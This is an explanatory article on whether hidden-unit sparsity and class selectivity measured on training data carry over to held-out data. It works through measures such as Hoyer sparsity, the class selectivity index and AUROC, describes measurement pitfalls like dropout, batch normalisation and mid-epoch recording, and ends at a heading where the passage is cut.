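# Do Neuron Sparsity and Selectivity Measured on Training Data Hold on Held-Out Data?

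## Sparsity and selectivity of hidden units, and what it means for them to hold on new data

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit, into a prediction by passing it through one or more layers of hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer, applies a fixed function (the activation function) to the sum, and outputs one number, its activation for that input. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, each filter produces a map of numbers called a channel. Researchers usually average the map and treat the channel as a single unit.

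Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions fit a set of labelled examples, the training data. Held-out data are examples from the same source that were not used in training, such as the test set on which researchers report accuracy. Researchers don't accept accuracy on the training data as proof that a network is good, because a network can memorise its examples, but they scrutinise descriptions of hidden units less closely.

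The most common descriptions of hidden units are sparsity (how few units respond to an input, or how few inputs a unit responds to) and selectivity (how strongly a unit prefers one class of input). Both are statistics of activations over a set of examples, and papers differ in which set they use. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, computed their selectivity index on the test set. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, computed the same index for AlexNet, an early image classifier, on its training data. They started with about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept those AlexNet classified correctly. Either choice is defensible, but the resulting numbers can be safely compared only if the choice makes no difference.

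Measuring sparsity and selectivity on held-out data instead of training data could make a large difference. We describe a unit as "responding to 3s" to predict what it will do when it receives a new 3. If the description fits only the 3s in the training data, it reflects how the network stored those images and little about the digit itself. In an extreme case, Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of a data set and trained networks to fit them anyway. Any preference a hidden unit in such a network acquires for a label must come from memorised images, and it disappears on new images with equally arbitrary labels. Ordinary networks fit real labels but also memorise some examples, so we have to measure how much of a unit's description holds on new data.

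### Sparsity

The activations of one layer form a table $H$, with a row for each of $N$ inputs and a column for each of $n$ units. Population sparsity describes how few units respond to a given input, which is a row of $H$. Lifetime sparsity describes how few inputs a given unit responds to, which is a column. Both terms come from neuroscience. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) explains that population sparsity there concerns the neurons firing at a given moment, while lifetime sparsity concerns one neuron's firing over its life.

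The simplest score is the fraction of inactive responses. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, defines it for unit $u$ as

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|H_{iu}|\le\varepsilon\,\big],$$

where $H_{iu}$ is the unit's activation on input $i$, $\varepsilon$ is a small cut-off, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A unit that stays silent on 850 of 1,000 inputs scores 0.85. Counting along a row instead of down a column gives the population version. Averaged over the whole table the two versions must agree, since both count the same silent cells. That convenience belongs to threshold counting: *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* notes that under other definitions population and lifetime sparsity can differ even when all cells are equally sparse.

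Leon's results hint that the choice of data matters. The paper gives the average silent fraction of a 1,000-unit layer on the training examples alone, and again (as lifetime sparsity) on the training and test examples together. In one task, with 200 examples in each set, a variant of the network has 0.822 on the training data and 0.836 on the combined data. The sets are equal in size, so the combined figure is a plain average and the value for the test examples alone must be about 0.850. In another variant the figures are 0.842 and 0.883, which puts the test value at 0.924. These test values are calculated from Leon's figures and assume that the combined evaluation covers the lifetime score, as the paper's description implies. If so, units were silent more often on inputs that the network had not been fitted to. In Leon's other task, the two figures agree to three decimals in several variants,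 but this is weak evidence that the training and test values match. The test set there has 100 examples against 1,000 for training, so a gap of 0.01 would move the combined figure by less than 0.001.

Counting silent responses has an obvious drawback. Once an activation clears the cut-off, 0.11 and 0.9 count the same. Hoyer sparsity, which dates from 2004, uses the sizes:

$$\text{Hoyer}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{d}-\dfrac{\sum_j |x_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}}}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

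for a list $x$ of $d$ activations. Take four activations, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1):

- The sum is 1.2.
- The squares add up to 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.84, and the square root of that is 0.917.
- The ratio is 1.2 / 0.917 = 1.31.
- With $d=4$, the score is (2 − 1.31) / (2 − 1) = 0.69.

Hoyer sparsity is 0 for four equal activations and 1 when only one of the four is non-zero. Doubling every activation doesn't change it, because the sum of the activations and the square root of their summed squares both double. It also removes one arbitrary choice, the cut-off below which a response counts as silent. If three of four activations lie between 0.05 and 0.15 and the fourth is higher, the fraction of silent responses is 0.75 with a cut-off of 0.15 and 0 with a cut-off of 0.05.

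The score depends on the length of the list. *DeepHoyer* (2019) reports that the measure meets five of the six criteria that Hurley and Rickard set out for sparsity scores, and *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) identifies the one it fails, which is that repeating a list should leave its sparsity unchanged. Repeating the four activations above to make a list of eight lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.53. This doesn't affect comparisons of population sparsity between data sets, because the list always has one entry per unit in the layer. For lifetime sparsity, the list has one entry per input, so the score changes with the size of the data set. The effect is about 0.6 per cent of the score with 60,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, but about 12 per cent with 100 and 25, which an investigator could easily mistake for a real difference between the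 data sets.

How to compute and interpret Hoyer sparsity also depends on the activation function. The score makes sense for activations that are zero or positive, such as those of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for any negative sum. *Sparseout* (2019) applies it to a layer of 512 ReLUs. Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, used 256 sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and could therefore sum the activations without taking absolute values. If a function also outputs negative numbers, this plain sum can push the score above its maximum of 1. For example, (0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) scores 1.35. Taking absolute values keeps the score in range, and *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) does this when scoring the hidden vectors of language models, but an activation of −0.9 then counts as a strong response. Sigmoid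 units output 0.5 when their weighted sum is zero, so a layer whose weighted sums are all near zero can look densely active.

Neuroscientists often prefer the Treves–Rolls index, which compares the squared mean of a neuron's responses with the mean of their squares. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) argues that this index and a thresholded count can give widely different values for the same neurons whenever responses are graded. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) computed both a thresholded share and a rescaled Treves–Rolls index and found the same overall trend in each. However, its thresholded "sparsity" is the share of neurons above the threshold, while Leon counts the share at or below it, so it is worth checking that two sparsity values run in the same direction before comparing them.

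### The class selectivity index

For selectivity the usual choice is the index of Morcos and colleagues, which some papers call CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity). Average a unit's activation over the inputs of each class. Let $\mu_{max}$ be the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ the mean over all the other classes. Then

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}.$$

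A unit whose average activation is 0.60 on its preferred digit and 0.20 on the rest has a selectivity of (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.50. Selectivity is 0 if the unit's average is the same for all classes and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. A dead unit, which never activates, would give 0/0, so *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds 0.0000001 to the denominator. The dead unit then scores 0, the same as an active unit that responds equally to all classes.

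The index depends on the zero point of the activations. Adding 0.5 to every activation of the unit above raises its averages to 1.10 and 0.70. The difference is still 0.40, but the index falls to 0.22. Negative averages can push the index outside its range, so it requires non-negative activations, just as Hoyer sparsity does.

The larger weakness is that the formula uses only class averages. For example, two units that both average 0.60 on their preferred class and 0.20 elsewhere will both score 0.50. Unit A might output exactly 0.60 for every member of the class and 0.20 for everything else, which identifies the class without error. Unit B might output 1 for 60 per cent of the class and 20 per cent of the other inputs, and zero otherwise, so it would miss two members in five and give many false alarms.

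In generated data from Gale and colleagues, a unit that outputs zero for every image except one scores a perfect 1.0 for that image's class. A unit whose most active inputs all belong to one class scores only 0.06 when other classes activate it almost as strongly (class averages of 0.9 and 0.8 would give this score). Zero activations are also common in real networks. One AlexNet unit with an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies output zero for 596,734 of the 721,536 images in the analysis, including 72 of monarch butterflies. When most activations are zero, the index largely reflects how the zeros are distributed across classes. This is the index's most troubling property when it is measured on training data, since a few memorised images could account for a unit's score.

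A unit that carries information about several classes can have a low selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues concede this for units with a little information about every class, but units with a lot of information can score low too. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on five digits and zero on the other five, with no overlap. It splits the digits perfectly into two groups, yet its index is 0.38, below the 0.50 of the less precise unit B. It also has no single preferred class, because five are tied.

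Gale and colleagues recomputed the index for each unit's second-best class and found it almost as high as for the best one. The averages were 0.821 for the second-best class and 0.844 for the best in one late layer of AlexNet, and 0.831 and 0.848 in the next. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so calling it a maypole unit relies on a difference of 0.005.

### Other measures, and how far they agree

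An alternative is to use only a unit's strongest responses. Precision is the share of the top-activating inputs, typically the top 60 or 100, that belong to a single class. The butterfly unit had 59 monarchs among its top 60 images, a precision of 0.98, but this does not measure how it responded to the rest of the 1,241 monarchs in the data. Precision also depends on how many members of the class are available. If a held-out set has only 50 monarchs, the precision of the top 100 cannot exceed 0.50. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, also start from the top images (at most 100), and count how many classes are needed to cover a fixed share of their activation. The score is 1 if one class is enough, and falls as more are needed.

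The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) uses every input. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the class activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. For unit A above, it is 1.0. For unit B, a member produces the stronger activation with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.44, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. AUROC therefore distinguishes two units that the class selectivity index does not. It depends only on the order of the activations, so negative values and shifted baselines cause no problems. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists variants of AUROC, along with recall, precision, overlap and correlation, among the measures researchers use to check what a unit responds to.

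A high AUROC can still overstate a unit's selectivity when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, a threshold that only 5 per cent of other-class images exceed lets through about fifty of those images for each image from the unit's class. Gale and colleagues found a similar effect in AlexNet. They set each unit's threshold where it best separated a class from the rest, and even for the best unit, 96 per cent of the images above the threshold came from other classes.

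Information-theoretic scores take into account what a unit's activity reveals about several classes. Leon's specialisation score uses entropy to measure how unevenly a unit's activity spreads over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit that averages 0.60 on one digit and 0.20 on each of the nine others has a class selectivity index of 0.50 but a specialisation score of 0.04. The two measures are on different scales, so calling a unit "moderately selective" is meaningless without naming the measure. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, define selectivity through mutual information, the amount that a unit's activation reveals about a label. The highest value they found in a network for tabular data was 0.73. They warn that their score tends to rise when fewer concepts are compared, so a held-out set that lacks some of the training classes would shift it even if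 the unit had not changed.

These measures don't agree very closely on the same units. Across AlexNet units, Gale and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between precision and the class selectivity index. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11. Measures can also move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues report that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of channels and raised their mutual information with the class.

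In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four measures of face selectivity on the same activations from a VGG-16 network trained to recognise faces and objects. One was a face selectivity index with a cut-off of 0.3, which corresponds to a response about twice as strong to faces as to other images. The others were d′, which divides the difference between the two average responses by the spread around them, and two statistical tests. When they scored each position of a channel's map separately, the index marked up to 20 per cent of positions as face-selective, while the other three measures marked at most 3 per cent. When they pooled each map into one value per channel, d′ marked the most, up to 35 per cent.

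Some of that comes from where the cut-offs lie. However, Lado and Dobs also compared rankings, which cut-offs don't affect. In the last convolutional layer, d′ and the two tests ranked channels similarly, but the index ranked them differently. Agreement also increased with depth in the trained network, and from a middle layer onward it was higher than in an untrained one. This is a short study of one category in one type of network, but it is enough to rule out converting a training value on one measure into a held-out value on another, because the relation between measures changes with layer and training. A comparison between data sets has to use the same measure for both, and its result applies only to that measure.

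### Three claims behind "the metric generalises"

If a researcher reports that the class selectivity index generalises from training to held-out data, this could mean that the layer's average is the same on both, that each unit's value is the same, or that each unit prefers the same class. People conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The following figures, invented for a layer of four units, show how one claim can be true when another is false.

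| Unit | Index, training | Preferred digit, training | Index, held-out | Preferred digit, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Layer average | 0.50 | | 0.50 | |

The layer average is exactly the same on training and held-out data because unit 1's value fell by as much as unit 2's rose. Both units keep their preferred digit, so a stable preference does not guarantee a stable value. Unit 3 keeps its value but changes its preferred digit. Only unit 4 keeps both its value and its preferred digit.

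A small change in class averages is enough to produce a unit like Unit 3. For example, a unit might average 0.70 for the digit 1 and 0.68 for the digit 8 on the training data, with a mean of 0.30 over the nine digits other than 1. Its index is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.40. If the averages for 1 and 8 swap on the held-out data, each moves by only 0.02 and the index is still exactly 0.40, but the unit's label is wrong because it now responds most to 8. AlexNet's maypole-and-chainsaw unit is about that close to switching labels.

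If every unit keeps its value, the layer average stays the same too, but the average can stay the same while individual units change. Neither claim determines which class a unit prefers. In practice, each claim needs a tolerance rather than exact equality, because two finite samples differ by chance and small samples push the index upward even for a unit with no preference.

Population sparsity is computed for each input, and the held-out inputs differ from the training inputs, so only its average can be compared between the two sets. Lifetime sparsity and class selectivity are computed for each unit, so a unit's training value can also be compared with its held-out value. Of the three measures, only class selectivity gives each unit a preferred class.

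Whether the average or each unit's own value matters depends on the use. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need selective units, so they added a term to the training objective that pushed average selectivity down. The term acted on small batches of training data, and they measured the result over the whole test set. In one network, average selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of test accuracy. The average is the right quantity for their purpose, and the experiment is decent evidence that a change in average selectivity imposed on training data goes in the same direction on new data. It doesn't show whether the training and test averages were equal, or whether any individual unit kept its selectivity value or its preferred class. Park's comparison of training and test values on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, also concerns averages.

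Someone who labels a unit a butterfly detector, or removes it to try to impair butterfly recognition, relies on that unit's own value and preferred class, which a layer average cannot establish.

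## Measuring training and held-out data under the same conditions

A train–test gap is informative only if the two measurements differ only in the data. Ordinary training programs introduce other differences because they zero some activations at random, distort the training images, and change the weights while the training data pass through. Any of these can produce a false gap in a network that responds to both data sets in the same way, and other mistakes can hide a real gap.

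The following procedure removes these differences:

1. Save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment of training.
2. Load it and switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off behaviour meant only for training.
3. Turn off augmentation (random crops, flips and shifts of the training images), but keep fixed preprocessing, such as the scaling of pixel values, for both sets.
4. Pass both data sets through these weights without updating anything.
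5. Remove held-out examples that nearly duplicate training examples, then use the same number of examples per class from each set.
6. Apply the same pooling and the same activity threshold to both sets.
7. Store the results for every unit.

A quick test of the code is to run the same images through it twice, once as "training data" and once as "held-out data". The stored values should agree almost exactly. Small differences can come from rounding, because graphics processors may add numbers in a varying order, according to the documentation of Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Any larger difference is a fault in the code. The test can't detect duplicates or unequal class mixes, because those are problems with the data.

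### Weights that change during an epoch

An easy error to miss is recording training activations during an epoch (one pass through the training data) and held-out activations only at the end. This saves time because the network computes activations for every training image anyway, but the weights change after every batch. With 60,000 training images in batches of 50, as in Park's baseline, they change 1,200 times per epoch. The training average then combines activations from 1,200 slightly different networks, while the held-out value describes only the final one.

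Suppose a layer's population sparsity climbs steadily from 0.10 to 0.20 during an epoch and is identical on both data sets at every moment. The training average is 0.15 and the held-out value is 0.20, a false gap of 0.05. If sparsity climbs only from 0.300 to 0.301 in a later epoch, the training average is 0.3005 and the false gap is 0.0005. For a steady climb from $s_{start}$ to $s_{end}$,

$$\text{false gap}=s_{end}-\frac{s_{start}+s_{end}}{2}=\frac{s_{end}-s_{start}}{2}.$$

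The error is smaller if the rise slows during the epoch. For example, if the rise from 0.10 to 0.20 follows a parabola that levels off at the end, the training average is 0.167 and the false gap is 0.033.

This false gap shrinks as training settles, so it looks just like a real gap that closes because hidden units gradually come to respond to new data the way they do to training data. Park found that sparsity and selectivity tended to rise over training with three optimisers (the rules that update the weights) and to fall with a fourth, Adagrad. The same recording mistake would therefore make the held-out values look too high with the first three and too low with Adagrad.

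The same thing happens to the loss, the error that training reduces. Keras displays a training loss averaged over the epoch's batches, but it computes the test loss with the weights from the end of the epoch. The early batches generally have a higher loss, so the test loss can be lower than the training loss.

Averaging training activations over an epoch can understate a unit's class selectivity even if that selectivity never changes. For example, a unit might average 0.60 on the digit 3 and 0.20 on every other digit for the first half of an epoch, then switch to 0.60 on 8 and 0.20 on the rest. Its selectivity index is 0.50 throughout. Averaged over the whole epoch, its activations are 0.40 for 3, 0.40 for 8 and 0.20 for the others, which gives an index of only 0.29, while held-out data measured at the end of the epoch give 0.50. Few units would switch so abruptly, but any drift in a unit's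 class preferences distorts the training averages in the same way.

The remedy is a second pass over the training data with the weights fixed, which takes much less compute than an epoch of training because it involves no weight updates. If published curves lack this pass, readers can roughly correct the population sparsity comparison by comparing the training value with the mean of the held-out values at the start and end of the epoch. In the first example, that mean is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, and the false gap disappears. This correction assumes that sparsity rises steadily during the epoch. It doesn't work for class selectivity, because calculating the index from averaged activations doesn't give the average of the individual indices.

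### Evaluation mode and augmentation

Dropout sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero during training. In Keras, a dropout layer in training mode also scales up the remaining activations, and in inference (evaluation) mode it does nothing. A layer of 256 equally active units has a Hoyer sparsity of 0. If dropout sets half of them to zero, the Hoyer sparsity rises to 0.31 and the fraction of silent responses rises from 0 to 0.50. An investigator who leaves dropout on for the training data and off for the held-out data will conclude that the layer is far less sparse on new images.

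Dropout affects a layer's sparsity more than its class selectivity. When it sets half the layer's activations to zero at random and doubles the rest, each class average stays about the same. A large gap in sparsity between training and held-out data, with almost no gap in selectivity, is therefore a reason to check whether dropout was on. Later layers receive noisier inputs, so their selectivity may shift.

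Batch normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts a mean from a unit's values and divides by a standard deviation. PyTorch computes both from the current batch during training, but by default uses running estimates during evaluation. In training mode, a unit's activation for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch.

The worst case is a batch that contains only one class. Suppose that, before normalisation, a unit averages 3 on its preferred digit and 1 on all others. In mixed batches, its average for the preferred digit stays higher than for the rest. In single-digit batches, normalisation subtracts 3 from the preferred digit's values and 1 from the others', so every class average becomes 0 and most of the unit's selectivity disappears. This can easily happen by accident, because Keras never shuffles validation data, although by default it shuffles training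 data held in ordinary arrays at each epoch. If the held-out images are in class order and someone passes them through a network that is still in training mode, selectivity will show a large false gap between training and held-out data.

Training mode also changes the network, because held-out data update batch normalization's running estimates. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* gives this as a reason for using evaluation mode. By default, each new batch contributes a tenth of the updated estimate, so after ten held-out batches, about 65 per cent of the estimate comes from held-out data. Later measurements, even in evaluation mode, are then of a network that has partly adapted to the held-out data.

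Evaluation mode is easy to confuse with other settings. PyTorch's *inference_mode* switches off the bookkeeping needed to calculate weight updates but doesn't change the mode of dropout or batch normalisation, so the programmer also has to call `model.eval()`. Freezing the weights isn't enough either. In Keras, freezing a batch normalisation layer also puts it in inference mode by default, but freezing any other type of layer doesn't, so a frozen dropout layer can still drop activations.

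Some PyTorch networks keep no running estimates and use batch statistics even in evaluation mode. For these, the investigator should shuffle both data sets and use the same batch size and class mix. Running both sets in training mode would also match the conditions, but the measurements would describe a randomly disturbed network rather than the one that makes predictions.

Augmentation changes the images instead of the network. Suppose a unit averages 0.60 on unaltered 3s, 0.50 on randomly shifted 3s, and 0.20 on other digits whether or not they are shifted. Its index is 0.50 on unaltered images and 0.43 on shifted ones. If only the training images are shifted, the index will be 0.07 lower on training data than on held-out data, even though the unit responds equally to training and held-out 3s when both are unaltered or both are shifted. Augmentation could instead raise another unit's index,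 since it may affect that unit's response to other digits more.

The network was fitted to the randomly shifted images, so one could reasonably treat those as the real training data. A comparison that does this should shift the held-out images at random in the same way. It then answers a slightly different question from a comparison of unaltered images, so the report should state that both sets were altered.

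### Choosing comparable examples

A difference in class mix between the training and held-out data mainly distorts sparsity. Suppose a unit is silent on 10 per cent of 3s and 90 per cent of other digits. If 3s make up a tenth of the training data, the unit is silent on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the inputs. If they make up a fifth of the held-out data, it is silent on 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The unit behaves identically in both sets, so the gap of −0.08 comes entirely from the different share of 3s.

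The class selectivity index averages within each class first, so proportions alone don't shift it, but a missing class can. The `validation_split` option in Keras takes the last part of the data without shuffling. If ten equally large classes are stored in order, a 20 per cent split puts the digits 8 and 9 in the validation set and leaves none in the training data. A unit that averages 0.60 on 3s and 0.20 on everything else would score 0.50 on the training data and 0 on the validation data. (The network would also never have learned to recognise an 8 or a 9, which is a bigger problem than the false gap.)

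Training and held-out sets with equal class proportions can still differ in size, which affects both lifetime Hoyer sparsity and the class selectivity index. Matching the number of examples in each class is therefore better. In the version of Tiny ImageNet that Leavitt and Morcos used, each of the 200 classes has 450 training images and 50 test images. A matched comparison would use 50 of the 450 training images, chosen at random, and repeat the draw several times so that the result doesn't depend on one selection.

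Any filter must also apply to both sets. Gale and colleagues' values come only from correctly classified images, so comparing them with values from an unfiltered held-out set would mean comparing easy images with a mixture of easy and hard ones.

Near-duplicates across the training and held-out sets make the gap between them look smaller than it is. This can happen, for example, when neighbouring frames of one video are split between the two sets. Suppose a unit's average activation is 0.80 on training images of its preferred class, 0.60 on new images of that class, and 0.20 on other classes in both sets. Its selectivity index is 0.60 on the training data and 0.50 on new data, a true gap of −0.10. If a fifth of the held-out images in the preferred class are near-copies of training images and activate the unit just as strongly as those images do, the held-out average rises to 0.64 and the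 index to 0.52, which shrinks the measured gap to about −0.08. The duplicates should be removed from the held-out set. Removing them from the training measurements wouldn't help, because the network has already learned from them.

### Pooling, thresholds and inactive units

Morcos and colleagues pooled each convolutional channel by averaging its map, as did Leavitt and Morcos. Others might take the map's maximum. If one position out of 100 has an activation of 0.8 and the rest are zero, the average is 0.008 and the maximum is 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.05, the channel is silent if pooled by average and active if pooled by maximum. It's easy to mix pooling methods by mistake when comparing a new held-out measurement with a published training value, though few people would do so when measuring both data sets in one program.

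The cut-off above which a unit counts as active must be the same number for both sets. If a researcher sets it separately for each set, at the level that 5 per cent of a unit's activations exceed, every unit will be active on 5 per cent of the inputs in both, however much its behaviour differs between them. Choosing the cut-off on the training data and applying it unchanged to the held-out data avoids this.

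If activations are shifted to remove negative values, the same constant should also be used for both data sets. Leavitt and Morcos shifted weighted combinations of units by subtracting each combination's minimum. A single extreme image could set that minimum, so it may differ between training and held-out data. Because the index depends on the zero point, subtracting a different minimum from each set would produce a false gap.

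Nearly silent units can produce the largest gaps. Leavitt and Morcos added 0.0000001 to the denominator of their index, and Park did the same after a few experiments returned undefined values. This constant prevents undefined scores for completely silent units but doesn't make the scores of nearly silent ones reliable. Suppose a unit outputs 0.5 for one of 6,000 training images of the digit 4 and zero for every other image in both sets. Its average for 4 is 0.000083, far larger than the constant, so its training index is 0.999. Its held-out index is 0, so a single response produces a gap of almost −1.

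Units that are silent on both data sets score 0 twice, so a layer with many of them will seem to have very stable selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos found that the number of dead units in one of their networks was related to how strongly they pushed selectivity up, so this distortion could differ between networks in the same study. A sensible rule is to set a minimum level of activity in advance and report how many units fall below it on the training data, on the held-out data and on both. Leaving out units that are silent only on the held-out data, without reporting them, would hide some of the clearest failures to generalise.

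For each unit and data set, it's best to keep the average activation and number of examples for each class, along with the fraction of silent responses. For 256 units, ten digits and two data sets, the class averages are only 5,120 numbers. An investigator can use them to recalculate the index with a different constant, and to check whether the preferred digit changed and how close the runner-up was. Park's algorithm keeps the mean and standard deviation of selectivity across the layer, which is enough to plot how the layer's selectivity changes over time but not to match a unit's training value with its held-out value.

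### The data used in earlier studies, and the need for a third set

Most of the selectivity values in this literature come from test data, including those of Morcos and colleagues and those in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. Morcos and colleagues also used training data in a separate experiment, scaling random noise by each unit's variance on the training set. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, used the entire "clean" test set, which excludes the artificially corrupted images that the paper also studies. Park used the test set for the main experiments to be consistent with earlier work. Gale and colleagues are the exception, as they used AlexNet's training images.

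Leavitt and Morcos's regulariser, the term that pushed selectivity up or down, also produced a selectivity value for every training minibatch. These values were suitable for steering training, but subtracting them from the test results would not give a valid train–test gap, because the weights were still changing and the networks were in training mode. The samples were also much smaller. A minibatch of 256 images from CIFAR10, which has ten classes, contains about 26 images per class, compared with 1,000 per class in the test set.

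Park's algorithms record test activations after each epoch of training. Park doesn't specify, when describing the comparison between training and test values, whether the training activations came from a separate pass at the same point, so a reader can't rule out that weight changes between the two measurements contributed to the differences.

An investigator who uses the held-out measure to choose a checkpoint needs a third data set to estimate the gap without bias. Two are enough if the checkpoint is fixed in advance, for example by always using the last epoch. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true average selectivity of 0.52 on the training data and 0.50 on new data, and each held-out measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten held-out values will average about 0.515. Someone who picks that checkpoint will report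 a gap of about −0.005 on average, when the real one is −0.02. In practice the same images are used for every checkpoint, so the errors are partly correlated and the bias is smaller, but not zero. A third data set that played no part in the choice would give 0.50 on average.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network's reliance on individual units might show when to stop training. On MNIST, the network's tolerance for losing units began to fall when the training and test losses began to diverge. Anyone who used held-out selectivity to choose a checkpoint would need fresh data to measure the gap between training and held-out selectivity.

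Leavitt and Morcos chose the epoch with the highest accuracy on a validation set and reported selectivity from the test set. They also used validation data to search for the most selective weighted combinations of units, then measured the selectivity of those combinations on test data. The validation set usually has to come out of the training data. For example, Keras' *Training & evaluation with the built-in methods* reserves 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images for validation, which leaves 50,000 for fitting the weights and all 10,000 test images for the final measurement.

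## Comparing the two sets of values point by point against the identity line

In a scatter plot, each hidden unit is one point, with its training value on the horizontal axis and its held-out value from the same checkpoint on the vertical axis. Both axes should cover the same range at the same scale (0 to 1 for the class selectivity index), so that the identity line, y = x, rises at 45 degrees. A unit lies on the line if its two values are equal. Otherwise, its vertical distance from the line is its train–test gap, and it lies below the line if its held-out value is lower.

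The plot suits measures that give each unit its own value, such as lifetime sparsity and class selectivity. For population sparsity, one can plot only layer averages.

For class selectivity, it helps to colour each point by whether the unit prefers the same class on both data sets, since the point's position doesn't show this.

### Why each point should be one unit

In a layer of two units, one might score 0.2 on training data and 0.6 on held-out data, while the other scores 0.6 on training data and 0.2 on held-out data. In a plot with one point per unit, both points lie 0.4 vertically from the identity line, so neither unit's training value is useful for predicting its held-out value. A plot with one point per layer averages the two units into a single point at (0.4, 0.4), exactly on the line.

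Averaging over a whole network can hide even more. Leavitt and Morcos average selectivity over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so a layer of 64 units counts as much as a layer of 512. If every unit in the small layer scores 0.04 higher on held-out data and every unit in the large layer 0.04 lower, the differences cancel in the network's average, even though eight in nine of these units are less selective on held-out data.

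Plots with one point per epoch, such as Park's for MNIST, also show layer averages, and they tend to make the two sets of values look closer than they are. If average selectivity climbs from 0.1 to 0.6 during training, the points spread out along the identity line because both values rose, and a gap of 0.03 is hard to see against a range of 0.5. These plots are still a fair way to show how a layer's average gap changes over time.

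### Reading departures from the line

When nearly all the points lie below the line, something has lowered the held-out scores across the whole layer. The units may respond less selectively to images the network hasn't seen, the held-out images may be harder, or the two measurements may have differed in something besides the data. The way the gap varies from unit to unit can help somewhat in distinguishing these causes, but its interpretation depends on the formula for the measure.

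For example, suppose every unit responds 10 per cent less strongly to new members of its preferred class and no differently to anything else. If no other class overtakes the preferred one, an index of 0.20 falls to 0.15, 0.50 falls to 0.46, and 0.80 falls to 0.78, so the gap shrinks as the score rises. Now suppose instead that each unit averages 0.60 on its preferred class in both data sets, but its average on the other classes is 0.05 higher on held-out data. An index of 0.20 then falls to 0.14, 0.50 falls to 0.41, and 1.00 falls to 0.85, so the points lie farther from the identity line at higher scores.

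The index depends only on the ratio of the preferred-class average to the average for the other classes, so an investigator can plot the natural logarithm of that ratio instead. If every unit's preferred-class average falls by 10 per cent and its average for the other classes stays the same, every point moves down by 0.105. A band of points parallel to the identity line is therefore well explained by a proportional loss of response to the preferred class. Units that never respond to the other classes have no finite ratio, so they have to stay on the ordinary plot.

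The gap between training and held-out scores could grow with the training score for several other reasons. Memorised images may inflate the highest training scores most. The held-out activations may have a higher baseline, which would lower the scores of selective units most. Chance errors in the training scores also cause regression to the mean, which tilts the points in the same direction even if the true scores are the same on both datasets. The plot alone can't distinguish these causes.

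Some measurement errors leave a recognisable pattern. If dropout is on for the training data only and silences half of all activations at random, a unit that would be silent on a fraction $f$ of inputs without dropout scores $(1+f)/2$ on training data and $f$ on held-out data. The points then lie along the line y = 2x − 1, from (0.5, 0), for a unit that always responds, to (1, 1), for one that never does. Real differences between the data sets are very unlikely to produce that line.

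When the points scatter widely on both sides of the identity line but the average gap is near zero, there may be too few images per class to measure each unit well. The units may also really respond differently to new images, some more selectively and some less. More data helps separate these explanations, because four times as many images in each set would halve the scatter due to chance and leave real differences unchanged.

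If most units lie near the line and a few lie far from it, the stored class averages can help explain the outliers. A unit that responded to one training image of a 4 and to nothing else lies near the bottom right corner, at about (1, 0). If the outlying units all prefer the same digit, the held-out images of that digit may be unusual or mislabelled. If they prefer different digits and respond often, they are more likely to reflect a real failure to generalise.

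Points also pile up at the ends of the scale. Dead units all sit at (0, 0), where forty of them look like a single dot, so the plot should show the number of units at each corner. A unit with a training value of 1 can't score higher on held-out data, so points along the right-hand edge can only lie on or below the line, and their one-sided scatter is partly due to the scale.

### The same plot for accuracy

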